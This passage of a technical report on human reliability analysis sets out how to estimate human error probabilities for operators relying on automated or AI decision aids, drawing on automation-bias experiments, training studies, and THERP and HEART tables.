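| Action carried out once confirmed | 0.36 (Manzey and colleagues) |

The rates don't rise from one row to the next. The people and tasks differ too much between rows for this to disprove an effect of stage, but it does mean a study with the right stage may be a poor match if its task is very different.

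If the only suitable study used an aid at an earlier stage, the analyst should keep its rate and record whether that rate is probably too high or too low. Suppose the plant's aid recommends actions, but the best available rate is 6 in 14, from an aid that names a diagnosis. The estimate is 0.43, with an interval of 0.20 to 0.68. Doubling it because the plant's aid crosses the boundary would give 0.86, which no evidence supports. The analyst should instead note that the true rate may be higher than 0.43 and check whether the safety decision would change at 0.68. If it would, the plant needs a simulator test of its own aid.

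Aids that act unless vetoed need a different event in the risk model, because doing nothing now lets the wrong action happen. Suppose that an operator fails to look in time in 30% of cases, and accepts the wrong action in 45% of the cases where they do look. If the aid only recommends the action, it happens with probability

0.70 × 0.45 = 0.32

If the aid acts unless vetoed, the probability is

1 − 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.62

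The operator's judgment is the same in both cases, so the whole increase comes from what happens when time runs out. Failing to veto is a commission error in the automation-bias sense, because the aid proposed something wrong, but an omission error in the older HRA sense.

People may also behave differently when they know that the aid will act without them. Manzey and colleagues cite a process-control experiment by Lorenz and others in which participants with a veto-type aid spent more time checking its diagnoses than participants whose aid only recommended actions. The veto group also performed better manually after the aid failed completely. But the veto came with a fixed time interval, so the two groups worked under different time pressure, and practice also affected the results. The experiment is a reason not to assume that a higher degree of automation always means less checking, but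 it doesn't justify a lower HEP for an aid with a veto.

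## Adjusting for how often the aid fails

Researchers make the aids in their experiments fail often so that they have failures to study. Skitka's aid failed on 12 events in 100, and the dermatologists' AI was wrong about 5 images in 24. A deployed aid may fail once in several hundred or several thousand uses. An analyst who applies an experimental error rate unchanged assumes that people catch a failure as readily after months of correct output as they do a few minutes after the last failure.

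### Why total risk usually still falls

A more reliable aid leaves people fewer failures to catch, but they will probably miss a larger share of them. If *q* is the aid-failure prevalence and *a*(*q*) is the conditional error rate at that prevalence, then

uncaught failures per use = *q* × *a*(*q*)

With invented error rates, the total might change like this:

| Aid fails | Share of failures missed | Uncaught failures in 10,000 uses |
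|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 0.40 | 400 |
| 1 time in 20 | 0.85 | 425 |
| 1 time in 100 | 0.90 | 90 |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 0.95 | 9.5 |

The first improvement slightly increases the number of uncaught failures, because the error rate more than doubles while the number of aid failures only halves. With further improvements, the number of uncaught failures falls steeply. An error rate can't exceed 1, so a rate of 0.40 can grow by a factor of 2.5 at most. Any aid that fails less often than 1 time in 25 must therefore leave fewer uncaught failures than the original.

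The same ceiling limits how far a laboratory rate can underestimate the rate at work. If people miss 40% of failures in an experiment, the rate at work can be at most 2.5 times as high, but if they miss 2%, it could be up to 50 times as high. An analyst therefore needs much more justification for applying a low rate than a high one to a workplace where failures are rarer.

The calculation also assumes that nothing else changes. If a hospital trusts a better aid enough to drop the second reader, or to run 100 times as many cases through it, harm could increase.

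### The first failure

Molloy and Parasuraman tested rare failures in 1996 by making an automated monitor fail only once in a session. People who had several tasks were less likely to notice the failure if it came late in the session than if it came early.

*Near-Perfect Automation* (Sibley, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) also used very few failures. Its 73 participants supervised three automated search feeds for 40 minutes, during which the automation made one miss and one false alarm. Only 34% of participants identified the miss and 67% identified the false alarm, which gives error rates of 0.66 (interval 0.54 to 0.76) and 0.33 (0.23 to 0.44). The study has no unaided baseline because nobody searched the feeds without automation, and only the earlier of the two failures was a true first failure.

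Participants who didn't detect the failures came to trust the automation more, while those who did trusted it less. People who have just missed a failure are therefore the most likely to miss the next one, and if nobody at their workplace tells them about the miss, they will count it as another success for the automation.

The first failure also allows a fair comparison between wrong and missing advice. In earlier experiments on decision aids, people could have expected one kind of error more than the other. In the process-control simulation by Wickens and colleagues, both kinds surprised people after several trials with a perfect aid, so expectation can't explain why wrong advice did more damage. Losing the advice also slowed people's diagnoses. The published summary gives only the direction of these effects, which isn't enough to estimate an HEP for either failure.

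Experienced people show a first-failure effect too. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes a simulation with 48 people who had worked in air traffic control. An aid gave them perfect advice on avoiding conflicts for several blocks of traffic, then recommended a maneuver that would send an aircraft into other traffic. Participants resolved fewer conflicts on that trial than when the advice was correct. The loss was much smaller for the half who had a display of the aircraft's altitudes, which made the new conflict visible. The size of any adjustment for rarity therefore depends on how easily the user can see that the aid is wrong.

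Not every experiment finds that people miss more failures when failures are rarer. The nurses and physicians in the study by Choudhury and colleagues accepted the first wrong recommendation no more often than later ones. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment*, participants detected failures about as well on displays that were 70% reliable as on those that were 95% reliable. But each participant watched all the displays together, and seems to have formed one opinion of the whole system. A 95% reliable display also fails 1 time in 20, so this result is weak evidence about aids that fail 1 time in 2,000. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people detected failures less well when reliability stayed constant than when it varied, so the spacing of failures can matter as well as their number.

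### Unexpected events in the cockpit

The largest collection of first-event data comes from pilots. In *Predicting the unpredictable*, Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009) pooled 26 simulator and flight studies in which pilots met an event they had no reason to expect, such as an aircraft appearing on the runway or a controller issuing an invalid instruction. The pilots missed 32% of these events, although all of them were clearly visible or otherwise detectable.

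| Event | First one the pilot met | Later ones |
|---|---|---|
| All events | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Outside the window | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Inside the cockpit | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Hooey and colleagues suggest that the difference is missing inside the cockpit because pilots already expect instrument problems, so the first one in a simulator isn't truly surprising.

These are rates for missing an unexpected event, and in many of the studies no aid had failed. One comparison comes close to an omission error, though. Some pilots flew with a "highway in the sky", a cockpit display that draws the planned flight path as a route through the air. It guides the pilot but doesn't warn of hazards outside. For the first surprising event outside the window, the miss rate was 55% with the display and 33% without it, an excess error of 0.22.

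Pilots also caught obvious errors much more often than subtle ones. When controllers sent instructions by text alone, pilots missed 54% of the impossible ones (such as a "climb" to a lower altitude) and 85% of those that were possible but inappropriate.

Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, analyze largely the same studies, so their results aren't independent confirmation. They caution that many of the studies of first events outside the window included the highway display, which may have inflated the 0.50. They had also hoped to use accident reports, but the pilots had eventually noticed the problem in nearly all the relevant ones. A "miss" in a simulator may therefore correspond to a late detection in a real aircraft, and whether that counts as an error depends on how much time the failure event allows.

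Most of the simulator studies that could contribute had limits. Many tested general aviation pilots flying alone, and a two-person airline crew might miss less.

### Rare targets in visual search

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even without an aid, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a standard laboratory search has a target on half the trials, while about three or four in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have it.

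Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* compared expert readers' performance on the same cancers in two settings. The readers missed more of them in the clinic, where 1% of cases had cancer, than in a laboratory set where half did. The settings differed in more than prevalence, but the readers believed the clinic cases were real patients, which should, if anything, have made them more careful there.

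Missing a larger share of targets when they are rare can be sensible, as can demanding more evidence when an aid is silent. An ideal observer with a *d*′ of 2 who considers misses and false alarms equally bad would miss 16% of targets at 50% prevalence and about 90% at 1%, so a high miss rate for rare targets doesn't have to come from boredom.

Adding people may not help. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labeled images at several prevalence levels, and individuals missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms as prevalence increased. Combining several people's judgments reduced most of the error rates. But in one experiment individuals missed more than half the targets at 10% prevalence, and there the combined miss rate *increased* with the number of judgments. Suppose three independent reviewers each miss 60% of targets and the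 majority decides. The majority then misses

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.65

If each reviewer missed 30%, the majority would miss only 22%. A risk model that treats a panel of reviewers as a stronger barrier could get the direction of the effect wrong when targets are rare. Letting any one reviewer raise the alarm would avoid this but produce more false alarms.

Cancers that the aid leaves unmarked are rarer still. If 4 women in 1,000 have cancer and the aid leaves 10% of cancers unmarked, a radiologist sees an unmarked cancer once in 2,500 patients. In an experiment where half the images have cancer, the same aid would leave a cancer unmarked in one of every 20 images, which is 125 times as often. Papers usually report how often the aid was wrong, but the analyst needs the share of all cases in which it failed to mark a real event.

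The order of work also matters here. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people missed fewer rare cancers overall when they searched the image before seeing the aid's marks, with no increase in false alarms.

### Whether an unreliable aid is worse than none

In their 2007 review of imperfect diagnostic aids, Wickens and Dixon estimated that an aid is worse than none if it is right less than about 70% of the time. This became a popular rule of thumb. In his 2021 talk, Wickens put the threshold at 75%.

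As a rough test, we can repeat the break-even calculation for the pilots in icing conditions with data from two other experiments. If correct advice lowers the error rate by *g* and wrong advice raises it by *h*, the aid breaks even when its reliability is *h* / (*g* + *h*).

| Experiment | *g* | *h* | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals, immediate advice | 0.32 | 0.41 | 56% |
| Dermatologists | 0.03 | 0.07 | 69% |
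| Pilots in icing conditions | 0.12 | 0.59 | 83% |

The rule falls in the middle of these values, but they vary too much for it to work as a cut-off. The pilots needed a more reliable aid because wrong advice was so damaging and correct advice helped them only modestly. People who are nearly always right on their own would need an even more reliable one.

People don't always follow a less reliable aid less often, though doing so would reduce the harm. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites evidence that people may keep depending on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable, even when they would do better to ignore it.

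The rule is of little use in a risk model because it concerns average performance. An aid that is right 99.9% of the time easily satisfies it, but its users may still miss two-thirds of its failures.

### How well users know the aid's reliability

Skitka's students underrated their aid, and people in the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues reacted too weakly to additional errors. An analyst predicting how often users will check an aid therefore can't safely assume that they know how often it fails and respond sensibly.

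*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) separates two abilities that such results don't distinguish. Sensitivity (not *d*′ here) is whether a user's estimate rises and falls with the aid's true reliability, and calibration is whether the estimate matches that reliability. Someone who guesses 60%, 70% and 80% for aids that are right 80%, 90% and 100% of the time is perfectly sensitive but badly calibrated. The study varies how long people use the aid and how noticeable its errors are, and both are likely to differ between a laboratory and a workplace.

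Reliability can also drop unannounced, for example after a software update. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyzes when 60 people first reported such a drop. The aid began at 75% or 90% reliability and lost 0, 5 or 10 percentage points. The analysis covers periods of 20 to 100 trials.

Some of these drops would be hard to notice even for a user who counted every failure. An aid with 90% reliability fails about 10 times in 100 uses, but anything from 4 to 16 failures would not be unusual. At 85% it fails about 15 times, which is still inside that range. Drops are even harder to notice when failures are rare. If an aid's failure rate doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, there is a 14% chance that the next 1,000 uses contain no failures. An analyst therefore shouldn't assume that users will become more careful when a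 reliable aid gets worse.

Checking can also decline while the aid's reliability stays the same. The aid that Schuler and Yang tested was silent on 70 trials and wrong on 11 of them. Over 100 trials, the share of silences that students accepted without checking rose from 44% to 65%, and the number of students who accepted more than 90% of silences unchecked rose from 8 to 20 out of 41. The students got feedback after every trial, so they could learn about the misses. They could see the surveillance images only by switching displays, so anyone who didn't check when the aid was wrongly silent was certain to miss the threat.

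### Extrapolating to the workplace

The best starting point is a study in which each person encounters one failure after a long run of correct performance by the aid. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) measured whether people detected a single failure over three sessions. The robotic-arm experiment in Wickens's talk is another good example. Participants practiced for several hours with correct guidance, completed six more trials without a failure, and then received wrong coordinates on the seventh. A group steering the arm manually also received wrong coordinates, which provides the unaided baseline that many studies lack.

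If a study has several failures per person, the analyst should ask for the results of the first failure alone. In the second AutoCAMS experiment, for example, pooling all 88 students would give an error rate of 0.125, but the rate for a first wrong diagnosis was 0.20.

First-failure data require many participants because each person provides only one observation. Once someone has caught the aid in an error, or learned of one afterward, later failures won't surprise them in quite the same way. Giving 40 people 500 trials each still yields only 40 first-failure observations, and an observed rate of 0.50 would have an interval of 0.35 to 0.65. Narrowing it to 0.45 to 0.55 would take about 385 people. Giving different people different failures also helps.

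Warnings lower the measured rate for much the same reason. People who expect an error look at the evidence more often and need less of it to reject the aid's answer. Experiencing failures seems to teach this better than hearing a warning. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, 80% of students who had only heard a warning missed the first silent failure, compared with 18% of those who had experienced such failures in training. Hooey and colleagues attribute the lower miss rate on later events to forewarning, but their review excluded studies that cued pilots to the event, so the pilots had experienced an earlier event rather than received a warning. A workplace user has usually read a warning too, perhaps two years ago, so the analyst should note what participants heard and how recently.

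When only repeated-failure data exist, the pilot review offers a crude conversion. It works on odds, the probability of an error divided by the probability of no error, so the result can't exceed 1. The odds of missing an event were 2.3 times as high for first events as for later ones overall, 3.3 times as high outside the window and no higher inside the cockpit. Skitka's aided students missed 41% of unannounced events, which is odds of 0.69:

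| Multiplier for the odds | Estimated omission rate for a first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 0.41 |
| 2.3 | 0.61 |
| 3.3 | 0.70 |

The multipliers come from comparisons between different studies, and the highway displays may have inflated the largest. Still, the 0.66 that Sibley and colleagues observed is within the range. The experiment by Bahner and colleagues produced 0.80, so 0.70 isn't a safe upper limit.

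Schuler's meta-analysis provides another rough check. In it, unchecked acceptance of silence rises about 9 points for every 10 points of accuracy. In Schuler and Yang's experiment, students ended up accepting 65% of silences unchecked when 84% were right. Extending the slope to an aid whose silence is almost always right adds 14 points, for an unchecked share of 0.79. Few of the studies in the meta-analysis can have used aids that reliable, so the relationship may stop being linear well below that accuracy.

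With results at three or more prevalence levels, the analyst can plot the log-odds of an error against prevalence on a logarithmic scale. Suppose people miss 30% of failures when the aid fails 1 time in 3, 42% at 1 in 10 and 55% at 1 in 30. The log-odds rise by about 1.05 for each tenfold drop in prevalence. Continuing the line to 1 in 3,000 gives an error rate of 0.91. If the effect instead levels off at 1 in 30, the rate stays at 0.55. These results don't show which is right, so the risk model should use a range of 0.55 to 0.91, widened to account for uncertainty in the three measurements.

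A model of attention could eventually replace the straight line. Wickens and colleagues tested one that predicts whether a pilot will notice an event from how conspicuous the event is, how much effort it takes to look toward it, how likely the pilot thinks it is and how much it matters. Its predictions were within 14 percentage points of the observed miss rate in all six conditions they compared. But those conditions all came from simulators, where even an event that a pilot meets once in an afternoon is far more frequent than one that a pilot meets once in a career.

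Planting failures in a deployed aid's output avoids most of this extrapolation, provided that the test doesn't change the error rate it measures. If the aid fails 1 time in 1,000 and the organization plants an error in every fiftieth case, reviewers face about 21 times as many failures as before, and the measured error rate will probably be too low. Planting one failure per reviewer, and explaining the test only after every reviewer has had theirs, comes much closer to real conditions. Frequent planting is also unlikely to solve the underlying problem. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

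## Adjusting for expertise and training

"Experienced" can mean at least four things when an analyst uses it to justify a lower error rate. An operator may be good at diagnosing faults without help, may have used this particular aid for years, may know a lot about AI in general, or may have seen the aid fail.

These affect different parts of the error rate. If *u* is the unaided baseline and *s* is the share of would-be-correct answers that people lose when the aid fails, the total error rate is

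*a* = *u* + *s* × (1 − *u*)

| Kind of experience | Likely effect on *u* | Likely effect on *s* |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at the task | Lowers it | Lowers it if skilled people can see more easily that the aid is wrong |
| Long use of this aid | Raises it if unused skills fade | Raises it if people check less, lowers it if they learn where the aid fails |
| Knowledge of AI | None | Could go either way |
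| Having seen the aid fail | None | Lowers it, at least for the same kind of failure |

### Experts and novices

Parasuraman and Manzey conclude in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that experts aren't immune to automation bias. Experts can still err less often than novices, and several of the clinical studies found that they do.

Part of such a gradient can come from differences in unaided error rates. In the mammography experiment, inexperienced radiologists erred in 80% of cases with wrong advice and very experienced ones in 55%, but nobody measured how often they erred without advice. If these baseline rates were 0.50 and 0.30, *s* would be 0.60 for the inexperienced group and 0.36 for the very experienced group. If the very experienced radiologists had been as easy to mislead as the inexperienced ones, their error rate would have been 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.72. Better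 unaided reading would therefore explain 0.08 of the 0.25 gap, and greater resistance to wrong advice would explain the other 0.17. With baselines of 0.60 and 0.10, *s* would be 0.50 for both groups, and the difference in baselines would explain the whole gap.

Real studies come close to both extremes. Student radiographers had an error rate 0.07 higher than qualified ones after a wrong verdict, but their rate was already 0.06 higher before any feedback. The aneurysm readers had almost equal baselines, so their steep gradient must have another cause, possibly chance.

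Experience can also make things worse. Among the pilots in the false engine-fire experiment, the more experienced ones were more prone to omission errors.

The West Point experiment by Kahn and colleagues shows how much the baseline can matter. Their model puts the probability of switching to wrong AI advice at 8.3% for cadets (interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2% for the public (15.0 to 21.3). These figures appear to leave out people whose first answer was already wrong. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than guessing between friend and enemy. If both groups did equally well in the main task, the total error rates after wrong advice would be roughly

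0.23 + 0.08 = 0.31 for the cadets

0.48 + 0.18 = 0.66 for the public

About 0.25 of the 0.35 gap would then have existed before anyone saw the advice. The cadets were also harder to mislead, losing about 11% of their correct answers compared with 35% for the public. Both baselines are probably too low because the practice rounds, unlike the main task, had no time limits.

Kahn and colleagues also report lower rates of 3.9% and 9.0%, which seem to include trials with correct advice in the denominator. Their rates for rejecting correct advice are 44.4% and 45.1%, but the number of trials roughly matches a count of every easier trial with AI advice, including those where the person already agreed with it. Under that count, someone who was right, received correct advice and kept their answer would be classed as "averse" to the algorithm. An analyst shouldn't use these two rates as override error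 rates.

### Knowledge of AI

The public sample came from a larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Each person classified ten aircraft by the shape of their wings and tail. After most answers, they saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn combined quiz results, exposure to news about AI, and experience with programming and AI applications into an index of AI background.

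People with the least AI background changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

The 16% can't serve as a commission error rate, because the advice was sometimes right. A fall in switching could mean fewer commission errors, more override errors or both. There is some evidence that knowledgeable people switched more selectively. Among those who had done poorly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than creating one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. But few people were at the top of the AI background index, which runs from 0 to 1. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31, and only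 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

The cadets knew more about AI than the public, but once Kahn and colleagues controlled for group, AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. Military training, motivation, or the three years between the two surveys could explain the cadets' lower rate.

Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to how often the public switched. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good calibration. But the researchers randomized whether the advice was correct, so the description did not indicate whether the advice was right. For risk models, I would instead conclude that people who have learned to respect testing may follow a certified aid's mistakes more readily.

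AI training doesn't yet justify a lower error probability either. The physicians in the ChatGPT trial had completed 20 hours of it and still erred in an estimated 38% of cases with flawed advice. They might have done worse without the training, but the trial had no untrained group. Sánchez treats findings from trials without the necessary comparison as signals that need further testing, which seems right here.

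### Practicing with an aid that fails

Training has the clearest effect when people experience the aid's failures for themselves. In the AutoCAMS experiment by Bahner and colleagues, half the students practiced with an aid that failed to report two of ten faults, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected. The other half practiced with an aid that reported every fault.

At the first silent failure in the main session, the omission rates were 18% in the first group and 80% in the second, consistent with 2 of 11 students and 8 of 10. The difference is 0.62, with an interval of about 0.19 to 0.81. At the second silent failure, the rates were 18% and 22%. The second group had apparently learned from one failure during the session what the first group had learned in training. In a real plant, however, the first silent failure might cause an accident.

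The training did not reduce commission errors. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, in which participants practiced with wrong diagnoses instead of silent failures. Those participants later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard a warning, but they didn't check the system more while the aid was silent. People seem to learn to distrust only the function that failed and to keep trusting the rest of the aid.

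Reichenbach and colleagues measured both checking and errors. Encountering one wrong diagnosis early in the session lowered the share of students who followed a later one from 9 in 44 to 2 in 44. The difference was 0.16, with an interval of 0.02 to 0.30.

| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | Errors without an earlier failure | Errors after an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (about half an hour) | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
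| 20 (about two hours) | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Most of the benefit comes from the half-hour groups. After two hours the difference was one student, so the experiment gives little direct evidence that the reduction in errors lasts even that long. The checking behind the benefit did last. Students who had seen the aid fail opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others, with no significant decline over the two hours. Their trust in the aid partly recovered in that time, so a trust questionnaire is a poor way to tell when training has worn off.

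The first column of errors also shows that students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to follow a wrong one than students who had seen five. This result comes from two hours of use, so it is weak evidence about the effect of familiarity gained over years.

### Warnings, crews and accountability

A lecture about automation bias is cheaper than simulator time, and Skitka tested one in her experiment on crews. Students received one of three kinds of training, with 96 individuals or pairs in all:

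| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | Commission rate |
|---|---|---|
| They *could* check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 | 0.64 |
| They *must* check it | 3.31 | 0.55 |
| They must check it, plus an explanation of omission and commission errors | 2.59 | 0.43 |

The full training lowered the commission rate by 0.21 compared with the standard instructions, with an interval of about 0.07 to 0.35 if the groups were equal in size. The evidence is much weaker than the report's test statistic of 12.80 suggests. The means and standard deviations imply a value nearer 3.8, which is still statistically significant. Adding an explanation of the errors to the order to check lowered the rate by a further 0.12, but the interval is about −0.04 to 0.28, so the explanation may have had no effect.

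The training didn't significantly reduce omission errors, possibly because an on-screen instruction gives people something to verify, but nothing reminds them to check when the aid shows no instruction. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions had no significant effect on either type of error.

Adding a second crew member did not reduce errors in the student experiment either. The pilot and co-pilot were both responsible for monitoring, but the co-pilot also had a sheet of multiplication problems, which stood in for radio and navigation duties. A colleague with no other task might catch more. NASA ran a parallel study with professional pilots and found that the bias persisted, but it tested only two-person crews, so its results can't be used to determine whether the second pilot helped. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) addresses the same question about crews and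 appears to be the published version of the student experiment, so an analyst shouldn't count it as a replication.

Organizations sometimes rely on accountability instead, for example by requiring a signature. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some of the airline pilots in their study that they would have to answer for their performance, which made no significant difference. Pilots who *felt* accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, so this doesn't show that an organization can reduce errors by telling pilots they are accountable.

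A later experiment with 52 students was more encouraging. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports that people made more identification errors with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80% of the time, except when the researchers held them accountable. This result covers all identification errors, so it can't be used to adjust the error rate after wrong advice.

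### Skill loss

People may lose skill at a task if an aid does most of it. In the colonoscopy study that Sánchez reviews, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before AI became routine and 22.4% afterward. In the commentary *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, van Zyl (2026) describes this as a 6% decline in diagnostic accuracy, but the figures are for the share of examinations with a finding, which fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth.

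To see what this could do to an error probability, suppose the doctors had originally found growths in 80% of the patients who had them. If the mix of patients stayed the same, they would now find them in

0.80 × 22.4 / 28.4 = 63%

The unaided baseline error rate has risen from 0.20 to 0.37. If the aid's failures lead doctors to err in a quarter of the cases they would otherwise get right, both before and after that rise, the total error rate goes from 0.40 to 0.53. This assumes that lost skill caused the whole decline in unaided performance.

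A risk model that includes outages of the aid should also use the higher baseline, which is the error rate of people who have grown used to the aid, because the rate from before its introduction may be too low. Van Zyl raises a related concern that trainees who learn the job with the aid may never acquire the skill. If so, ten years of service would be weak evidence of a low *u*.

### Reductions an analyst can claim

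The table gives the training results as multipliers for the odds of an error. The cautious value comes from the end of the interval nearest to no effect.

| Training | Error it reduces | Best estimate | Cautious value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with silent failures (Bahner and colleagues) | Omission | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| One earlier wrong diagnosis (Reichenbach and colleagues) | Commission | 0.19 | 0.91 |
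| Order to check, with an explanation of the errors (Skitka) | Commission | 0.43 | 0.75 |

The cautious values are safer because the experiments were small and used students. For example, the omission rate for a first failure, adjusted from Skitka's results, is 0.61, which corresponds to odds of 1.56. Multiplying those odds by the cautious value of 0.49 gives 0.77, or an error rate of 0.43. The best estimate would lower the error rate to 0.09, which is a large reduction to base on 21 students.

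An analyst shouldn't apply a multiplier for one kind of error to the other, or multiply two multipliers together, because these experiments didn't test those combinations. Nor should an analyst reduce the error probability for a general notice that the aid can make mistakes, since the students in all three experiments had received one, including those in the comparison groups. Years of service, AI courses, signatures and a second reviewer should also leave the multiplier at 1 unless the organization has its own data.

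All three experiments tested people only within hours of the training, so the reductions apply to the day of the training. For an operator whose last simulator session was six months ago, the base case should use the unreduced rate, with the reduced rate as a sensitivity test.

An organization could fill this gap fairly easily by training 300 operators and randomly dividing them into three equal groups, which would face one planted failure after a day, a month or six months respectively. If 30 of the 100 operators in a group missed the failure, the interval would be about 0.22 to 0.40, narrow enough to detect a large loss of the training's benefit. The organization should also count how often operators reject correct advice, since practice with an aid that fails on two of ten faults may make them too suspicious of one that rarely fails.

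## Comparing the estimate with THERP and HEART values

An analyst who enters an HEP of 0.3 or 0.5 in a risk model should expect the objection that the standard tables give 0.1 or less. The compilers of those tables were mostly thinking of workers and equipment, not of people who rely on an aid. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) describes research on human error as usually separate from research on AI failure, and lists joint analysis of the two among the field's remaining gaps.

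### THERP's values for a checker

In THERP, the closest match to a person reviewing an aid's output is a worker who checks a colleague's work. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, the draft edition of THERP, give these probabilities that the checker misses an error:

| Type of check | HEP | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Routine check with a checklist or written procedure | 0.10 | 0.05–0.5 |
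| Routine check without written materials | 0.20 | 0.10–0.9 |
| Special one-off check, such as a supervisor checking a novice | 0.05 | 0.01–0.10 |
| Active check, such as taking a measurement | 0.01 | 0.005–0.5 |
| Second checker of a routine task | 0.5 | Not given |

The upper limit of 0.5 for active checks is probably a misprint for 0.05. The final edition of THERP followed in August 1983, according to Minogue's NRC memo, *Research Information Letter No. 140*. An analysis that cites THERP should take the value and its error factor from that edition.

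Swain and Guttmann had no data on checkers in nuclear plants. They kept the value of 0.10 that an earlier reactor safety study had used for monitoring another person's work, because they found no evidence against it. Two other entries are based on the same judgment. They halved the value to 0.05 for one-off checks, reasoning that an unusual request makes people more alert, and doubled it to 0.20 for checks without written materials.

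Swain and Guttmann also drew on their experience of weapons production and on studies of factory inspectors, who missed between 10% and 70% of defects. THERP's value of 0.10 matches the lowest miss rate in those studies. Inspectors did worst when no more than 1% of items had a defect, when the inspection was passive, and when they had to look for several kinds of defect at once. Someone reviewing the output of a reliable aid often works under all three conditions. Swain and Guttmann preferred a low value because checks in nuclear plants are generally less passive and the checker usually knows exactly what to look for. This reasoning supports a low value for checking a valve, but gives little support for using one for reviewing an AI model's summary.

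The table also assumes that the check takes place (THERP has separate probabilities for skipping it) and that the checker can observe the error directly, without interpreting anything. Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, the companion to the handbook's final edition, add several general assumptions. The plant is operating normally, stress is at its optimal level, the control room is reasonably comfortable, and the staff have at least six months' experience in their jobs. Most of the handbook's values cover actions that follow rules, and Bell and Swain acknowledge that relatively little information exists on errors of interpretation or decision-making. At least two of these assumptions do not hold for an operator who receives a wrong diagnosis during an emergency.

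Swain and Guttmann anticipated something very like automation bias. They expected a checker who believes an operator is reliable to assume the work is correct, and often to miss even a clearly visible error. The AutoCAMS students who opened every reading and still followed the wrong diagnosis seem to have done the same with an automated aid.

The error probability of 0.5 for a second checker may be too low. In a factory experiment that Swain and Guttmann describe, inspectors found 45% of defects in the first round and about 15% more in each of the next two. If those are percentages of all defects, the second round missed about 73% of the remaining defects (40 of every 55). The inspectors also knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge, which workers on a routine shift would not.

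### HEART's task types and formula

Jerry Williams proposed HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, in 1985 as a quick method for any industry. The analyst picks the type of task that fits best and starts from its nominal value:

| Type | Task | Nominal HEP |
|---|---|---|
| A | Totally unfamiliar, done at speed with no idea of the likely consequences | 0.55 |
| B | Changing or restoring a system in one attempt, without supervision or procedures | 0.26 |
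| C | Complex, needing much comprehension and skill | 0.16 |
| D | Fairly simple, done quickly or with little attention | 0.09 |
| E | Routine, well practiced and quick, needing little skill | 0.02 |
| F | Changing or restoring a system by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 |
| G | Completely familiar, well designed and done several times an hour | 0.0004 |
| H | Responding correctly to a system command, with an automated supervisory system that interprets the system's state accurately | 0.00002 |

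A ninth type covers tasks that fit none of these. The analyst then adjusts the nominal value for error-producing conditions, which are HEART's performance shaping factors:

HEP = nominal value × Π[(*E* − 1) × *P* + 1]

*E* is the largest factor by which a condition can multiply the error probability, and *P* is the proportion of that effect, from 0 to 1, that the analyst thinks is present. Π means multiplying the brackets for all the conditions together. A result above 1 counts as 1.

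Type H applies only when an automated system interprets the situation accurately, so it doesn't fit every decision made with an aid. It can't cover commission errors, where the aid gives wrong advice, or omission errors, where the aid stays silent and so issues no command. The failure it describes, a wrong response to a correct command, is closest to an override error, but 0.00002 looks far too low for advice that calls for judgment. The dermatologists' override error rate was 0.30, 15,000 times as high.

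For a routine review of an aid's output, type E is a reasonable choice. Suppose that the aid's mistakes are fairly hard to distinguish from its correct output and that reviewers underestimate the risk. HEART has conditions for both, a low signal-to-noise ratio with a maximum of 10 and a mismatch between perceived and real risk with a maximum of 4. If the analyst sets *P* to 0.2 and 0.4, the HEP is

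0.02 × (9 × 0.2 + 1) × (3 × 0.4 + 1) = 0.02 × 2.8 × 2.2 = 0.12

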